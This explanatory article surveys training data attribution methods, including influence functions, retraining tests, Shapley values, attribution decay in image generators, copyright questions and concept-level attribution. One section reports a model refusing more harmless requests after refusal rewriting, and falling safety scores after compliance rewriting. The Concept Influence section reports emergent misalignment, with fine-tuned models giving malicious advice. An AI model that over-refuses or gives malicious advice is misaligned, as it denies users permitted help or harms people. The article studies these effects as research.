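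Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only where a training example affects a test image consistently, whatever the random choices. Such pairs of training example and test image were rare but appeared in every experiment.

Measuring one example's effect can take thousands of training runs. Suppose an imaginary neural network's predicted risk for one applicant varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and deleting a certain record lowers it by 0.1 points on average. With n independent runs that include the record and n that omit it, the standard error of the difference is 2√(2/n) points. Reducing it to 0.05 points, half the effect, takes 3,200 runs of each kind. If deleting a group of records lowers the risk by 2 points, eight runs of each kind are enough for the same relative precision.

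Training the models being compared with the same starting values and data order can cancel some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a faster attribution method, did this for a small language model trained on 1,024 passages of text. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the passages and 50 models on all but one, leaving out a different passage each time. Checking 50 passages therefore took 2,550 training runs.

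### Hiding a pattern from the model

Instead of measuring the effect of each example, researchers can remove all the text that teaches something specific and see whether the model still learns it. *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, used this approach to test influence functions on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The test had three steps:

1. Find every training sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, and set those sentences aside.
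2. Train one model on all the text and another without those sentences, to confirm that the first model learned the property from them.
3. Calculate influence scores for the first model and see whether the sentences appear at the top.

The researchers tested four grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For words like "anymore", which normally need a negative such as "not", the largest model was right 86% of the time when trained on all the text and 54% when trained without the relevant sentences.

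They also tested facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, by removing every sentence that contained both names, and sentences with only one of them if that name was uncommon. This had much less effect. On facts for which the text offered enough evidence, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points for a model trained on a general collection of text and by 3.2 for one trained on Wikipedia. In the first case, the filtered model got only 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, and in the second, only 261. The influence test used only these facts and the grammar questions on which the two models differed in the same way.

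The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property, both for the best of three versions of the influence calculation and for keyword search with BM25.

| Property | Influence scores | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions, such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
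| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | At most 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | At most 26% | Worse |

The 86% comes from the pattern that was hardest to remove. The largest model still handled "There are few cars" well after filtering, probably because the filter had missed some sentences. For "himself", the ten sentences that keyword search ranked highest all had the pattern. This is unsurprising, since the two sentences in a pair differ only in that word.

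The comparison for facts was unfair to keyword search. The researchers ranked sentences by their score for the correct statement minus their score for an incorrect one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel, so keyword search looks only for "France" and cannot favour sentences that also mention Paris. Keyword search did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Someone investigating a real output may also not know which statement is correct. For "himself" and "anymore", however, the influence scores worked well only when the researchers subtracted the score for the incorrect sentence.

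For facts in the Wikipedia model, the researchers also examined the top ten sentences from K-FAC, the most consistent of the three versions. About 66% mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a complete verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. They attribute the fragments to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

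A sentence without the property can still influence the model. "The boy hurt his knee" does not contain "himself", but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine words. Sentences that mention only Paris may make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. The precision figures measure how well the scores find the expected evidence, so a low figure does not prove that the scores are wrong. *Under the Influence* cites a study by Dai and colleagues (2026) that removed highly influential sentences that lacked the expected pattern. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some of the influential sentences had helped the model. The precision experiment used only one random seed, so it does not show how much the figures would vary between runs.

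### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Developers often want to use influence scores to change how a model behaves. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this use of the scores on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world.

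Luo and colleagues scored the examples used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from instructions paired with responses. They selected the 2.5% that should encourage the behaviour most ("helpful" examples) and the 2.5% that should discourage it most ("harmful" examples). One helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response was that a fictional character does not have one. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. After each change they retrained the model with the data in the same order, and they did the same with random examples.

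Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer made the model decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made it decline less often. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting random examples.

They found a similar pattern when they tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests. The table shows the model's scores on WildGuard, one of ten benchmarks in this test. A higher score means a safer model, and the unchanged model scored 0.937.

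| Change to the examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| Double their weight | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.514 | 0.657 | 0.677 |

The model's safety score rose slightly when the helpful examples were deleted and fell when their weight was doubled. Both changes are the opposite of what was expected, but they are small enough to be noise. Rewriting the responses to comply had a large effect even on random examples, so the fall to 0.514 was due more to the rewriting than to the selection. On another benchmark, the same kind of rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 with helpful examples and to 0.346 with random ones, so selection made almost no difference. Rewriting responses as refusals also made the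 model refuse more harmless requests.

The rewriting results show that the ranking can find examples worth editing even when deleting them achieves little. Deletion may achieve little because the model learns much the same thing from the remaining 97.5% of the examples. The results do not confirm the influence scores' predictions, which concern the effect of changing an example's weight rather than rewriting it.

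### Errors in tracing the training run

Methods that follow training step by step avoid some of the assumptions behind influence functions but have their own errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured these errors by leaving an example out of a single training step, repeating the rest of training exactly, and comparing the resulting change in loss with the method's estimate. This is a narrower test than removing the example altogether, since training often uses each example several times.

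The largest correctable error came from using a formula for the wrong training procedure. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient, but most modern models use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to past gradients.

In set B, the gradients of the three examples at a slope of 0 are 4, −8 and −24, which add up to −28. Without the example at x = 3, the total is −4, so a step of plain gradient descent would be a seventh as long. AdamW's first step depends on the sign of the gradient but hardly on its size, so removing the example would leave that step almost unchanged. A method that assumes plain gradient descent would still estimate a large effect.

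Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the usual one. The table gives rank correlations with the real effects.

| Model | Step size | Usual formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
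| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the estimate in the first row remained nearly useless despite a large relative improvement. Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each step as a straight line. This error grows with the step size and accumulates over later steps, so estimates are more reliable for examples used near the end of training. Deng and colleagues also found a way to predict, without retraining, which examples have large errors. In small image networks, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors.

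### Agreement between methods

Users who lack the resources to retrain a model might compare several attribution methods instead. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity measured by a separate model, and shared words.

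Rankings from different families had little in common, and even within a family the rank correlation was only moderate. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text similarity. This test can make methods look more alike than they are, because the prediction rule can reverse a ranking. Two methods could therefore predict each other well while disagreeing about which documents help and which harm.

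Some disagreement is expected because a document can resemble an output without having influenced it. The study did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so it does not show which method was right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company that wanted to deny using an author's work could run several methods and publish only the result that ranked her work lowest.

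*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) found that influence functions and TracIn could each rank training tasks consistently and still favour different tasks. It tested how well task rankings held up across random seeds and checkpoints, for models trained on artificial tables. On its measure of stability, influence functions scored 0.85, TracIn 0.80, TRAK 0.78 and a similarity method 0.70. Grouping the training tasks by the process that generated them raised all four scores a little, to between 0.72 and 0.91.

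### How to check a ranking

A developer who has the training data and can retrain the model can check a ranking as follows:

1. Write down the output to explain, the change to the data and the attribution method before looking at any results.
2. Calculate the ranking for models trained with several random seeds, and keep the examples that stay near the top.
3. Choose two comparison groups of the same size, one at random and one by keyword search or another measure of similarity.
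4. Retrain without the top group, then without each comparison group, using the same set of seeds each time.
5. Compare the changes in the output with one another and with the variation between seeds.

With the small lender's records, influence scores would give a clear result. The ten newcomers who defaulted would rank highest among the records that raise the applicant's 25% risk.

| Ten records removed | Output after retraining |
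|---|---|
| The ten with the highest influence scores | 0% |
| Ten newcomers, chosen for their similarity to the applicant | 25% on average, usually between 21% and 29% |
| Ten customers chosen at random | About 25% on average, usually between 23% and 27% |

If removing the top group changes the output no more than removing random examples does, the developer should not present that group as the explanation. If removing the group found by keyword search has as large an effect, keyword search is enough for that purpose. The random examples should resemble the top group in obvious ways, such as length, because removing long documents may change a model more than removing short ones. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) also compares against random removal when testing attribution for image generators.

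This procedure tests one ranking for one output. To test an attribution method more generally, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, predict each retrained model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reduced the number of training runs needed by correcting for the small number of subsets and for retraining noise. On an image network, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 had before. On image and text models, the corrected test could match the accuracy of the standard test, which trains five models per subset, with two to five times fewer training runs.

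Someone who can't retrain the model can still compare the top examples with random ones and with the results of a keyword search, and check whether the top examples have anything relevant in common. The top examples are only candidates for an explanation until someone tests the effect of removing them from the training data.

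## Outputs that depend on no single training example

The usual test of whether a training example mattered is to remove it and retrain the model. For some outputs, removing any single example has no effect, even though the output depends entirely on the training data. This can happen when the examples can replace one another.

### Two identical records

Suppose a lender's model copies the outcome of the past customer whose time in the job is closest to the applicant's. The lender has three records. Records A and B are identical, and each describes a customer who had been in the job for eight months and defaulted. Record C describes a customer who had been in the job for three years and repaid the loan. When an applicant has been in her job for eight months, the model outputs 1, which stands for default.

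| Records removed | Closest remaining record | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 1 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| C | A and B | 1 |
| A and B | C | 0 |

Every record has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the effects of A and B add up to zero. But deleting both records changes the prediction from default to repayment. Leave-one-out does not measure this joint effect because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

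Data Shapley values do reflect the dependence, because they average each record's effect on the output over all the orders in which the records can be added. If the model outputs 0 when trained on no records, A raises the output from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it is added before B, and B does so in the other half. A and B therefore each get a value of 1/2, and C gets 0.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, derive the general rule for training data that fall into groups in which any one example has the same effect as the whole group. If a group has m members and removing all of them lowers the measured value by ρ, each member's Shapley value is ρ/m. Each member's leave-one-out effect is zero whenever m is at least 2. With 1,000 copies of record A, each copy would get a Shapley value of 0.001, although the prediction would depend on the copies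 together as much as before.

A Shapley value of 1/2 is not enough to identify a duplicate. Two records that each independently raised the output by 1/2 would also have Shapley values of 1/2, but removing either would lower the output by 1/2. Telling the two cases apart requires both measures.

### Attribution decay

In August 2026 Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT reported in *Nature Communications* that single examples also lose their effect in image generators. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. One can compare the picture a model produces with the one it would have produced from the same noise if it had been trained without a certain image.

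MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes a way to avoid retraining for every image. The researchers built each generator as an ensemble of smaller parts trained on different slices of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every part that had trained on it. The remaining parts had never used the image, so the result is exact for that ensemble, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect of removing an image.

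For each generated picture x, Dai and Gifford produced the alternative pictures x₋ₖ, each without one piece k of the training data. They then measured the largest change that any one removal caused, which they call the counterfactual radius:

radius(x) = max over k of distance(x, x₋ₖ)

Dai and Gifford measured this radius for 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law, radius ≈ c/nᵃ, where n is the number of images and c and a are positive constants. If a were 0.5, for example, 100 times as many images would make the radius ten times smaller. They call this shrinkage attribution decay, and found it whether they compared the pictures pixel by pixel or by meaning, and also in models that follow text prompts.

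*Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a Kaptur article by the licensing consultant Paul Melcher, reports that for some ensembles the researchers removed every image of one person, or every work by one artist. One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, generated a picture whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture substantially. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones left a generated picture essentially unchanged.

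An ensemble might be insensitive to single images only because it combines many parts. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small sets of handwritten digits, and the decay appeared in those models too. This rules out the ensemble as the sole cause, but only at a small scale.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on photographs of faces, with no photograph in common. When each model had about 100,000 photographs, the two produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces did not resemble the photographs in either set. One could therefore replace the whole training set with similar photographs and get almost the same picture. With 100 photographs or fewer, each model reproduced its own training images. The length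 of training also matters. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), two models, each trained on 2,048 faces, at first generated nearly the same pictures, then drifted towards their own training images as training continued.

Dilution explains part of the decay. In the small lender's original records, deleting one of the 10 defaulters among 40 newcomers lowers the predicted risk from 25% to 23.1%. With 1,000 defaulters among 4,000 newcomers, deleting one lowers it only to 24.98%, but deleting 100, the same share as one of the 10, lowers it to 23.1% again. Dai and Gifford still found decay when they kept the removed share of the images constant, so dilution is probably not the whole explanation. They conjecture that the features that drive the model appear many times in the training images, much as the same default appears in both records A and B. If so, deleting duplicates from the training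 data, a common precaution against memorisation, could make outputs easier to trace.

Commercial image generators train on around a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble did, so applying the result to them is extrapolation. Whether large language models show the same decay is an open question. Removing facts had a small effect in *Under the Influence*, which is weak evidence that they do, but that experiment tested answers to set questions, not freely written text.

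### Does an unchanged output have a source?

Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output the same. If this is true of every piece, he sees little sense in attributing the output to any one of them. MIT goes further and says the connection between the output and its sources has disappeared.

Dai's argument holds for each image separately, at least if "affect" means that the output would have been different without that image. The stronger conclusion does not follow. In the lender's file of three records, removing any one record leaves the predicted default unchanged, but removing both A and B changes it. Dai accepts a version of this point in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, where he grants that the model would not exist if all artists withdrew their work.

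A small effect is also different from no effect. An inverse power law approaches zero without reaching it, and many tiny contributions can add up to the whole output. Random variation between retraining runs can hide such effects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) could detect the effects of single examples on a small network only by averaging over a very large number of retrained models.

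The same dispute arises over differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can noticeably change the probability of any output. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, describes a formal definition of credit under which a differentially private algorithm never has to credit any of its inputs, even though its output could still depend on them collectively. A definition based on removing one example at a time is reasonable for deciding whether one contributor's data made a difference, but it cannot show that a developer owes nothing to the contributors as a group.

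### Measuring the effect of a group

If an output depends on many examples together, the obvious remedy is to remove them together. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define a group's influence on a generated picture as

influence of group k = L(x; full model) − L(x; model trained without group k)

where L measures how well a model accounts for picture x. (It is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to x.) Training a new model without each group is slow, so GUDA starts from the full model and briefly trains it further to behave as if the group had been absent. Developers call this unlearning.

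Murata and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 pictures generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10, using the dataset's ten classes as the groups. The table shows how often the class each method ranked as most influential matched the one found by actual retraining. Random guessing would match 10% of the time.

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2.0 |
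| DAS (scores for single examples, combined) | 71.6% | 35.4 |
| Similarity between images | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| D-TRAK (scores for single examples, combined) | 60.9% | 30.5 |
| TRAK (scores for single examples, combined) | 11.8% | 31.0 |
| Retraining without each class | – | 207.8 |

GUDA's advantage over DAS is mostly speed. On 16 artistic styles, GUDA agreed with retraining 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. The retrained models all started from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and a style was removed only from the pictures added afterwards. The scores therefore do not cover anything Stable Diffusion had already learned about the style.

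Influence functions can also account for overlap. The usual estimate for a group adds up its members' separate influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, which is typically large when both would shift the model in similar directions. On six combinations of data and model, the new estimate tracked the effects of actually removing groups substantially better than the usual one. It doesn't help when the formula predicts that removing any one example would leave the model's parameters unchanged, because the pairwise terms are then zero too. For instance, if a model's only three training examples all lie exactly on the line y = 2x, the estimate for removing all three is zero, even though no data would be left to determine the line.

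Any group method also depends on how the groups are chosen. If the lender puts A and C in one group and B in another, the model still predicts default when either group is removed. A single artist may also be too small a group. Removing Thomas Jones had almost no effect, but removing every landscape painter of his century might have had a large one. At the other extreme, removing all the data always changes the output but doesn't show who contributed what. The most informative group is the smallest one whose removal changes the output, and it is hard to find because there are so many candidates. The largest training set in Dai and Gifford's study contains about 13 billion pairs of images and far more groups of three.

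Shapley values do not require examples to be grouped, but without grouping, a supplier can get more credit by submitting duplicates. If a photographer supplies one copy of a picture and an agency supplies two, the agency gets two thirds of the credit. If each supplier is treated as a single player, each gets half. Anyone who uses Shapley values to divide payments first has to decide whether to count copies or suppliers as players.

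### Memorised images

Sometimes a generated picture has an obvious source because it is nearly a copy of a training image. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for such copies by using Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. Among the resulting 175 million pictures, they found near-copies of 107 training images, including company logos and photographs of recognisable people.

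Most of the 107 copied images had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. Deleting one file would probably not have prevented the copy, so a test that removes only one file could measure zero influence. The source is one work stored in many files, so the test should remove all of them. A simpler case is Imagen, a generator from Google, which reproduced three unusual images that appeared only once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues did not retrain Imagen without these images, but coincidence is a very unlikely explanation for a near-exact copy of an unusual picture.

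Looser resemblance is much weaker evidence of influence. Dai and Gifford checked how often the training image most similar to an output was responsible for it. According to Kaptur, it almost never was in models trained on tens of thousands of images. This result partly restates attribution decay, since no image can pass the test if removing any one image leaves the output unchanged. It is still a reason for caution about tools that present similar works as influences. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) describes one that shows users of a music generator the training songs most like their output. The 26 people who tried it were overwhelmingly positive, but their reactions cannot show whether those songs influenced the music.

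Melcher also objects to press reports that a model could still produce the *Mona Lisa* after the painting was removed from its training data. He argues that if an output is recognisably a particular painting, the information came from the training data, which would still contain reproductions, crops and descriptions of a famous work after any one file was removed. The same applies to the suggestion in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) that a picture might still resemble a Picasso after all his work was removed, because other people's imitations and photographs of his paintings could remain.

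### Copyright claims

To prove copying in the United States, a rights holder must show that the two works are substantially similar and that the defendant had access to the original. According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford argue that an unattributable output helps to refute access. They also describe how a company could produce such outputs on purpose, by generating many pictures, measuring the radius of each and keeping those below a threshold. Dai told Yavuz he finds it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

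Legal scholars had already objected to a similar idea, near access-freeness, which requires that a model be not much more likely to produce a copy of a work than a model trained without that work. Cohen cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who reply that someone who copied a work from the plaintiff cannot defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The same objection applies when a model can still produce a picture after one file is removed because the training data contain other copies. Cohen also proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users extract a work verbatim, for instance over a series of prompts.

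Cohen's own test removes more of the training data. It deletes every item that derives from the protected work, including copies and adaptations, because a model could learn the work's protected expression from these without the original file. The question is then whether the user would still have been likely to produce a copy. Applying the test requires knowing which items derive from which works, and Cohen accepts that this is unrealistic for the enormous collections used to train general-purpose models.

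Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the new study gives reason to think attribution will fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. Some claims do not require tracing an output. Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained its model, whatever the outputs look like. Rights holders can also argue that generated works flood the market for their own. Two federal judges disagreed about that argument in June 2025. Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought it would often decide such cases, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument or gathered evidence for it. Melcher expects that winning with this argument will take licensing data and rate histories, not comparisons between images.

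## From which examples mattered to why they did

Retraining the small lender's model without the ten newcomers who defaulted shows that their records mattered, but not what the model learned from them. The most obvious thing the ten have in common is that they all worked at the same factory, but the factory was not one of the model's inputs. Because the model is so small, the lender can find the entry that made the difference by changing one entry at a time and retraining. Large networks have too many features and take too long to train for that, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

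### Regions of a training image

Bacha and George apply feature attribution to the training image instead of the test image. They call the method training feature attribution, and it has three steps:

1. Score the training images for one test image with Grad-Cos, the cosine of the angle between the two images' loss gradients.
2. Take a training image with a high score and calculate how the score would change if each of its pixels changed slightly.
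3. Draw the results as a heat map over the training image.

In symbols, with q for the test image and k for the training image,

map = ∂/∂xₖ cos(∇ℓ_q, ∇ℓₖ)

The map depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the dog if the test image shows a dog and the person if the test image shows a person.

In a linear model, the division is exact. Suppose a model gives each of two features a weight, and training includes a penalty of strength 1 on large weights. Only one training example, (0, 2) with label 2, has a nonzero second feature. For the query (0, 3), the model outputs 2.4, and the method assigns all of it to the second feature of that example. Removing the example would lower the output to 0. But the method divides up an output and does not measure the effect of removing an example. Without the penalty, it assigns 5.14 of the output of 8 to the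 last example in set A, the three points on the line y = 2x, although retraining without that example changes nothing.

To test the maps on real images, Bacha and George trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs. They kept only some of the pixels of an influential image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one step on the result. The table shows the average change in the loss on the test image, so a more negative number means the training step helped the network more on that image.

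| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels were clearly more useful than random ones until the researchers kept 70% of the image. However, the influential images came from a tenth of the data that the network had not trained on. The test therefore shows which pixels the network would learn from next, but not which ones it had already learned from.

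The method is most promising for shortcuts that are absent from the test image. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since the picture contained no square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square. An engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut, like the one in the X-ray study, would at least see it in these maps.

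Clark and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a conspicuous watermark whether or not the model relies on it, and a red square is also conspicuous. Bacha and George partly answer this concern. When they put the square on a larger share of the sheep, the network relied on it more, and the maps gave it more weight. Any mistake in choosing the training images still carries over to the maps. Influence functions worked less well here than Grad-Cos because they tended to pick the same outliers and mislabelled pictures for many different test images.

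### One element of a generated picture

Someone investigating a generated picture may care about only one element of it. If the picture is a pencil drawing of Pikachu, the owner of the character wants the training images that taught the generator Pikachu, but a method that attributes the whole picture may return other pencil drawings. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, narrow the question by running the generator with two prompts, "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". At each step, an image generator of this kind predicts the noise in an unfinished picture. The difference between the two predictions,

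ε(x; with the concept) − ε(x; without it)

is the direction in which the word "Pikachu" moves the picture. Concept-TRAK then uses an influence function to estimate which training images pushed the model's parameters in that direction.

In one test, the researchers trained a generator on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, then asked it for red triangles. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked training pictures shared the red triangle's shape or colour.

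| Method | Triangles | Red shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 80% | 90% |
| DAS | 100% | 0% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% |

Concept-TRAK produces a separate list for each concept, while the other methods produce one list for the whole picture. No training picture was both red and a triangle, so the two percentages for a single list can't add up to more than 100. DAS and D-TRAK reached that limit. In a similar test with photographs of faces, the researchers left out every smiling man with glasses, so a single list could average at most 67% over the three traits. DAS scored 67% and Concept-TRAK 97%. The results show that separate lists are useful, not that the older methods failed at their own task. Park and colleagues say those methods were not designed for this one.

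A harder test used Stable Diffusion, which had learned a new word from a few example pictures. The task was to find those examples among 100,000 other images. On 48 generated pictures, TRAK found 4% of the examples and the full version of Concept-TRAK found 96%. Aiming at the concept raised the figure from 4% to 26%, and most of the remaining improvement came from removing randomness from the calculation and scaling the gradients to equal length.

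These tests count a training picture as correct if it contains the concept or is one of the known examples. Park and colleagues consider the usual retraining test unsuitable for single concepts. The scores therefore show that the method finds relevant pictures, but not that a generator trained without those pictures would draw Pikachu worse.

### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) do run the retraining test on language models in *Concept Influence*. They also start from the problem that attributing a single output to training texts favours those that share its words. A developer who wants to know why a model gives malicious advice cares about the malice, which could appear in many differently worded answers.

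Inside a language model, each text produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The strength of the trait in a text q is then the product v · a(q), where a(q) are the text's activations at one layer. Concept Influence puts this strength in the place of the output or its loss in the ordinary formula:

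influence on the concept = ∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four sets of examples, each half harmless and half containing bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

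The researchers also derived two faster methods by leaving out parts of the formula. The first ignores curvature and compares the trait in a training response with the trait in the response the model would have given anyway. The second leaves out that comparison.

| Method | What it scores | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss for one output | 1,161 |
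| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of the trait | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)] | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a(training response) | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude the time spent preparing the curvature. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training examples were far from the trait, as when the examples contained mathematical mistakes and the trait was evil. But it did best on a real collection of conversations, where the aim was to make a model follow instructions without making it more harmful. Training on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. The filter measures what a text contains, not what removing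 it would do, so a developer who only wants cleaner data may not need attribution.

To find out what influential examples have in common, Kowal and colleagues grouped them with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features that people can often label. For a model that had answered a question about revenge with advice on weapons, the ordinary influence function selected groups such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence selected slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. Removing whole groups chosen by Concept Influence also changed the model's behaviour more than removing those chosen by the ordinary influence function.

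Grouping the texts by theme comes closer to an explanation than listing them does, but the shared theme may not be what the model learned from. The autoencoder came from Gemma, while the model under investigation was Qwen, so the groups describe how Gemma represents the texts. To check whether Qwen learned from the theme of criminality, researchers would have to rewrite the texts without it, keep everything else the same, and retrain the model.

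### How a record came to look as it does

Sometimes the model learned exactly what the records contain, but the records are wrong. Suppose the ten newcomers who defaulted were in fact long-serving employees who had left the job-length box blank, and the lender's software had entered zero. The ten files would look ordinary. Correcting them would reduce the applicant's predicted risk to zero.

*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding such causes. The system records each step of preparing the training data in a graph that links tables, rows and individual values to the operations that produced them. When a prediction looks wrong, SHAP ranks the columns, and influence functions or TracIn rank the training records. The user then follows the top results back through the graph, looks at the code of each operation, and can test a correction. The user needs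 these rankings because the full graph is too large and complex to search without a starting point.

Lazzaro and colleagues describe a demonstration and do not measure how often the system finds the right cause. If the ranking is wrong, the user will examine the history of a record that did not influence the prediction. Even a correct history can explain why a file contains "zero months", but only changing the entry and retraining can show that the model learned from it.

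### Models built to be explained

All of these methods work on models that were not trained to be easy to explain. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described the alternative in its paper on Steerling-8B. The company has a commercial interest in the approach, and the results below are its own. Julius Adebayo, the paper's last author, also led the scrambling tests and the X-ray study.

An ordinary language model turns a text into a list of numbers h, then multiplies h by a set of weights W_y to get a score for each possible word y. Steerling-8B has an extra layer between these two steps, which rewrites h as a sum:

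h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction in the model. Because the last step is a plain multiplication, a word's score is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. If the word "goal" scores 5, the football concept might contribute 3, unknown concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5.

Madsen and colleagues first had to create the known concepts. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, a program grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and a language model named them. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts, and Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels while learning to predict words. It also developed about three times as many unnamed concepts of its own.

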